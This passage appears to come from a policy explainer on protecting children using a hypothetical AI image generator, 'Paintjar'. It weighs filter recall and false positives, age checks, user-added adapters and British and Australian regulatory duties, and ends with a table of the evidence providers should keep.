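The filters' recall is just as uncertain. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 30.4% of sexual images, and a filter with the same recall would miss about 34,800 of the 50,000 unsafe images. Milder images are probably the hardest to catch, and a harmless prompt may be more likely to produce those than explicit pornography.

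The calculation also assumes that a safer model and a filter fail independently. If the model change removed 25,000 unsafe images that the 90% filter would have caught anyway, the filter would still miss the same 5,000 images and children would be no better off. Paintjar should therefore test the new model together with its filters instead of multiplying separate success rates.

### Do strong safeguards for everyone make age checks unnecessary?

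The calculation supports the view that model-level mitigations can meet the legal duties. Giving everyone the 99% filter leaves 500 unsafe images, compared with 725 when Paintjar gives it only to children it recognizes. It also protects a child who has a new account or is using a parent's tablet, and nobody has to show a document or scan their face. British and Australian rules both leave room for this approach.

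The strict filter would mainly disadvantage adults. If they made 45 million images a month and the filter wrongly blocked 2% of acceptable ones, they would lose roughly 900,000 a month. They would also lose pictures suitable for adults but not for children, such as realistic battle scenes. Some would switch to a less restrictive service, so a company may be reluctant to choose a standard strict enough for its youngest users.

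Supporters of age checks can also point to the 500 unsafe images that remain. An age check would add little if most of them are mildly suggestive, but the British rule may still require one if many are pornographic. The provider therefore has to know what kinds of image its safeguards miss, not just how many.

User-added adapters create a stronger case for age checks. Suppose children use adapters for a tenth of their images, and 10% of those images are unsafe. The adapters would then produce 50,000 unsafe images, in addition to 45,000 from ordinary use. If the strict filter's recall fell to 90% on the adapters' unfamiliar styles, it would miss 5,000 unsafe images from adapters and 450 from ordinary use. Children would see 5,450 unsafe images in total, more than ten times as many as before. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how an optional feature could undo the benefit of protecting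 everyone.

Paintjar probably couldn't blame the adapters' makers, because under the British Act, whoever makes a generation tool available on a service counts as controlling the pornography it generates there. Paintjar could offer children only adapters it has tested and require an age check before anyone loads any other adapter. This would protect children better than checking ages when people enter the service and then offering everyone the same adapters.

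The legal duties are less clear for sites that let people download models. In Ofcom's consultation, 5Rights asked about websites that supply models for all kinds of content but don't publish what the models generate. In its reply, Ofcom explained the duties on generation tools but didn't directly address these sites. An age check before the download may be the last protection such a site can offer.

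For a general-purpose generator with no sexual mode and no untested adapters, strong safeguards for everyone are a better starting point than age checks, which are most useful where a service deliberately offers adults something riskier.

### The acceptable images that filters block

A filter with a 2% false positive rate would block 99,000 of the 4.95 million acceptable images that children make on Paintjar in a month, or about one per child. Two out of every three blocked images would be acceptable.

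Filters would still block many acceptable images even if the model produced fewer unsafe ones. If the true unsafe rate were 0.1%, the same filters would stop about 4,900 unsafe images and block nearly 100,000 acceptable ones, or about 20 for each unsafe image they caught. A stricter filter usually blocks more acceptable images. If the children's filter wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable images and the general filter 2%, the number of acceptable images blocked would rise to about 475,000.

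The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects a child's freedom to seek information and to express ideas, including through art, and also calls for protecting children from harmful material. It binds Britain, Australia and every EU country, but not the United States. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the Convention said filters should be used only to keep harmful material from children, not to restrict their access to information.

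Wrongly blocked pictures aren't spread evenly among children, even if the average is only one a month. A child who draws robots may never be blocked, while a 15-year-old making a poster about breast cancer or a war might be blocked repeatedly. In its guidance on detecting illegal material, eSafety acknowledges that automated tools may be more likely to wrongly flag material from underrepresented groups, and it considers human review and appeals important for dealing with such errors. In its advice on age checks, eSafety also warns providers against over-blocking. Neither eSafety nor Ofcom sets a maximum false positive rate for image filters in the guidance.

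Model-level mitigations can restrict children less visibly than filters, which at least show that a picture was blocked. If a concept has been removed from the model, a child who asks for an anatomy diagram may get an incorrect one and never learn why. The child has no blocked image to appeal, so the provider has to look for these failures in its own tests.

Paintjar should accept more false alarms when blocking explicit sexual images and realistic gore, especially for younger children, because a child can usually try again after a mistaken block but can't unsee a picture. It should be more permissive with older teenagers' requests about health, history and art, and give them a quick way to challenge a refusal. One strict setting for everyone under 18 would be easier to run, but it would put the same limits on a 17-year-old's schoolwork as on a small child's drawing.

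### What evidence should a provider keep?

No regulator appears to have published standard tests for this purpose. A provider that relies on a safer model could make a good case for it with the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Tests by age group | Unsafe rates and wrongly blocked images for each group, with the rules the reviewers used |
| Harmless-prompt tests | Typical children's requests, repeated several times, with and without photos, saved preferences and adapters |
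| Retests | The same tests after every change to the model, filters or customization features, with results from before and after |
| Age check results | The share of children the service recognizes, and error rates for different groups |
| Complaint data | The number and type of complaints, the time taken to answer them, and what the provider fixed |

The tests should cover the finished service as a child sees it. If human reviewers checked 3,000 images for an age group and found none unsuitable, that would support a claim that the rate of unsuitable images for that group is below 0.1%. Each group needs a separate sample, because a picture that suits a 16-year-old may frighten a 13-year-old.

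Measuring a filter's recall takes more work. At an unsafe rate of 1%, Paintjar would have to make about 30,000 images from harmless prompts to find 300 unsafe ones. If the filter missed three of those, its measured recall would be 99%, but the true share it missed could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. The 95,000 children Paintjar recognizes might see between about 100 and nearly 1,400 unsafe images a month in total, instead of the 475 in the calculation. A provider that reports only "99% recall" leaves out that uncertainty.

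Retests matter even when the new model seems safer, because it may produce images that the old filter doesn't recognize. The provider should also keep each prompt that has failed before, with the child's personal details removed, and run it again after every change. This takes little work and can show whether an old problem has returned.

Complaint data can reveal failures that the testers didn't think of, but a low number of complaints doesn't prove that a service is safe. eSafety notes that if one tool gets many complaints and others get none, users may be unable to find or use the others' complaints systems. Paintjar should therefore check that a 13-year-old can report a picture in a few taps, and compare the number of reports with the unsafe rate in its own samples. If the samples suggest that children saw 725 unsafe images in a month and only two children reported one, the reporting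 system is missing nearly all of them.
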